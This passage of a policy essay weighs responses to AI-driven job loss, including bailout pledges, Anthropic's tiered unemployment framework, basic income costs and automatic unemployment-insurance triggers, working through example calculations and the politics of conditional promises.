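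The promise not to rescue AI companies is least useful if those companies prosper. An accountant who loses work to AI gains nothing from it when the companies are making record profits. Democrats who back both this resolution and Sanders's bill would also be promising to let companies fail after the bill had given the public half ownership of them.

### Construction jobs and growth

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 presents AI infrastructure as a source of work for electricians and other skilled tradespeople. This is true while companies keep building, but a crash would quickly make it false, and the workers might have no other jobs to move to. According to Casar's resolution, investment in factory construction was already more than 25 per cent below its 2024 peak in mid-2026.

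If AI displaces workers, the message could be right about tradespeople, because wages outside office work rise by a third in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. But it would offer little to a 50-year-old analyst who cannot become an electrician. Leicht thought Republicans could treat such losses as somebody else's problem. The Nation (2025), however, describes a tension between Trump's alliance with the technology industry and the working-class voters who elected him, and many of those voters are drivers, clerks or cashiers rather than electricians.

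"Growth first, with help if needed" appeals to moderates. Social democrats in parliaments come close to this message when they describe AI as a danger but mainly propose faster adoption. It is correct in the slow outcome and half right in the displacement outcome, because output still rises a great deal. Its weakness is "if needed", since help that a government has not prepared may take months or years to arrive. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Garekar that the Trump administration has cut federal programmes that help workers learn new skills. A politician could make the promise more believable by saying in advance what the help would be and what would trigger it.

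### Measures tied to the unemployment rate

A government can prepare for several outcomes without deciding which is most likely. For example, Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (June 2026) sets out three tiers of measures for three levels of unemployment.

| Tier | Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5% | Investment accounts for all working-age adults, training grants, wage insurance, tax credits for firms that keep and redeploy staff |
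| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, aid for the worst-hit industries, monthly payments for people without benefits, possible limits on the pace of displacement |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, new taxes, public jobs in care and education; possibly basic income or public wealth funds |

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone who lost a job takes another at lower pay. It would have helped the reader who used to make cabinets, and it addresses a loss of income that the unemployment rate doesn't measure. American evidence suggests that it gets people back to work and may pay for itself, but studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

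Some measures have to start before anyone knows whether they will be needed. The investment accounts, which could include shares in AI companies, need time to grow. At a 7 per cent annual return, $1,000 would become only about $1,310 in four years, so the accounts would do little for someone who lost a job in 2030. They would also lose value in a crash, for the same reason as Sanders's fund.

Measures that suit one outcome can be harmful in another. A tax credit for keeping staff might help a firm through a temporary shock. But Anthropic warns that if demand for human labour fell permanently, such measures could make matters worse by tying incomes more tightly to jobs. Anthropic would phase some of them out as conditions moved towards the third tier.

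Basic income belongs in that tier because it is expensive and pays everyone, whether or not they have lost anything. Paying $1,000 a month to about 265 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, or nearly 10 per cent of GDP. That is close to the 9 per cent that Korinek and colleagues calculate would restore office workers' lost income in their extreme scenario. But because the money would be split among all adults, a worker who had lost an $81,000 salary would get back only $12,000. Basic income would do more for people with low pay or no work history.

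In the slow outcome, a basic income might still reduce poverty, but job loss would be a weak argument for it. In a crash, a basic income would keep people spending, but it would cost much more than helping only those who had lost work. Anthropic lists basic income and public wealth funds as candidates for study and says it is not yet ready to advocate either.

Anthropic has an interest in a plan that lets companies sell AI now and has governments deal with the consequences later. The framework does say that, at the second tier, the company would support rules to slow displacement if they applied to all AI companies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also commits $350 million to research and a fellowship programme. But by the time unemployment reached 10 per cent, many employers would already have reorganised around the software.

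The threshold for the third tier is also vague, and a law would need an exact number. American unemployment peaked at 10.8 per cent in 1982, almost 15 per cent in April 2020 and about 25 per cent in 1933. Korinek and colleagues' 11.9 per cent would exceed only the 1982 peak, so a government could argue either way about whether the third tier had begun.

### Unemployment insurance that extends itself

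Most American states normally pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. A federal programme from 1970 extends them when a state's unemployment is high, but Anthropic notes that its triggers "can fire late and unevenly". Congress has also repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Anthropic suggests making the extension automatic and uniform across states.

Suppose Congress added 13 weeks of benefits for each full percentage point of national unemployment above 5 per cent. With unemployment at u per cent,

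extra weeks = 13 × (u − 5),

where u − 5 is rounded down to a whole number and is never less than zero. The first extra weeks would therefore start at 6 per cent. The table assumes a labour force of 170 million and a benefit of $450 a week. It also assumes that a quarter of unemployed people would be on the extra weeks at the peak of the crash, and half in the displacement outcome.

| Outcome | Unemployment | Extra weeks | People receiving them | Cost per year at that level |
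|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow spread | 4.6% | 0 | None | Nothing |
| Crash | 9.4% at the peak | 52 | 4 million | $94 billion, or 0.3% of GDP |
| Lasting displacement | 11.9% | 78 | 10 million | $237 billion, or 0.7% of GDP |

In the slow outcome, the law would cost nothing, so people who doubt the replacement claim would have little reason to oppose it. In the crash, it would support people who were dismissed, without anyone having to prove whether AI was the cause. The payments would also help them keep buying from shops and paying rent. The extra weeks of payments would end without a vote as employment recovered.

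The law would still start too late for some people in a crash. If unemployment rose from 4 per cent by 0.3 points a month, it would take almost seven months to reach 6 per cent, but someone who lost a job in the first month would run out of normal benefits after six months. A second trigger could prevent this by starting the extra weeks whenever unemployment was half a point above its lowest level of the past year. In this example, it would start them in less than two months. The law would still need the first trigger, because the second would switch off once unemployment had stayed at 12 per cent for a year.

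In the displacement outcome, the law would give displaced workers benefits for 104 weeks, but at $450 a week an analyst who had earned $81,000 would get less than 30 per cent of that salary. After two years the benefits would stop, even if employers still had no use for the analyst's skills. Anthropic would keep extending support then, but would move everyone towards the same basic amount instead of basing payments on old salaries. An office worker with a large mortgage might find that hard to accept, while a cashier could well think it fair.

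The old computer systems that many states use could also cause delays. During the pandemic, some states took months to carry out emergency extensions. A law that triggers extensions automatically would not work that way in practice until states replaced those systems, and replacing them would be useful under any forecast.

### What an unemployment trigger misses

The clearest effect of AI so far may be that employers hire fewer young people, and the unemployment rate is a poor measure of that. If employers hired 300,000 fewer graduates every year and none of them ever found other work, unemployment would take more than 11 years to rise from 4 to 6 per cent, an increase of 3.4 million people. In reality, many would take other work or stop looking, so the rate would rise even more slowly.

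Unemployment insurance would miss most of these graduates. The monthly payments in Anthropic's framework would cover new workers who had searched for some time without success, but they are in the second tier, so a graduate looking for work today, with unemployment at 4 per cent, would have to wait for a recession to get help. Congress could start the payments now, since they would cost little if few graduates needed them.

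The unemployment rate can also fall for bad reasons. In a labour force of 100 people with 11.9 unemployed, suppose four of the unemployed gave up looking. The rate would fall to

7.9 / 96 ≈ 8.2 per cent,

and the extra benefits would drop from 78 weeks to 39, although nobody had found a job. This is most likely in the displacement outcome, because people stop searching when they expect never to be hired.

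Falling pay would not set off the unemployment trigger, not even the 42 per cent drop for office workers in one version of Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. Anthropic therefore wants governments to also watch wages, underemployment, the size of the labour force and the labour share, but it keeps unemployment as the main trigger because people understand it and statisticians measure it regularly. A law could use several measures and respond to whichever worsened first. Such a law would help more people who needed support, but it would also pay out more often when the cause was something other than AI, such as an ageing population.

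### Whether voters reward a conditional promise

A promise that benefits will last longer if unemployment reaches 6 per cent is hard to campaign on. People who feel secure don't expect to need the money, and a graduate without a job wants help whatever the national rate. Voters also have to trust that a future government will not repeal the law before it applies. Politicians have a reason to avoid automatic triggers too, because a senator gets credit for voting for emergency benefits during a recession but probably not for having written an automatic rule ten years earlier. This may be one reason Congress has kept passing emergency extensions instead of fixing the 1970 programme.

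But refusing to bail out AI companies is also a conditional promise, and it is easy to campaign on because voters remember 2008 and know whom it targets. The part of the same resolution about automatic benefits gives voters no one to blame, and only the bailout part made headlines. A candidate could combine the two by promising that if the boom collapses, the money will go to people who lose their jobs and not to the companies. That slogan would work for a crash, but for lasting displacement the candidate would need to add a tax on businesses that profit from AI, which would mean opposing companies that are still making money and can pay for advertisements.

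A trigger can still be useful without winning votes. Congress could include one in a larger budget bill that passes for other reasons, and the trigger would pay out even if the members who wrote it had since lost their seats.
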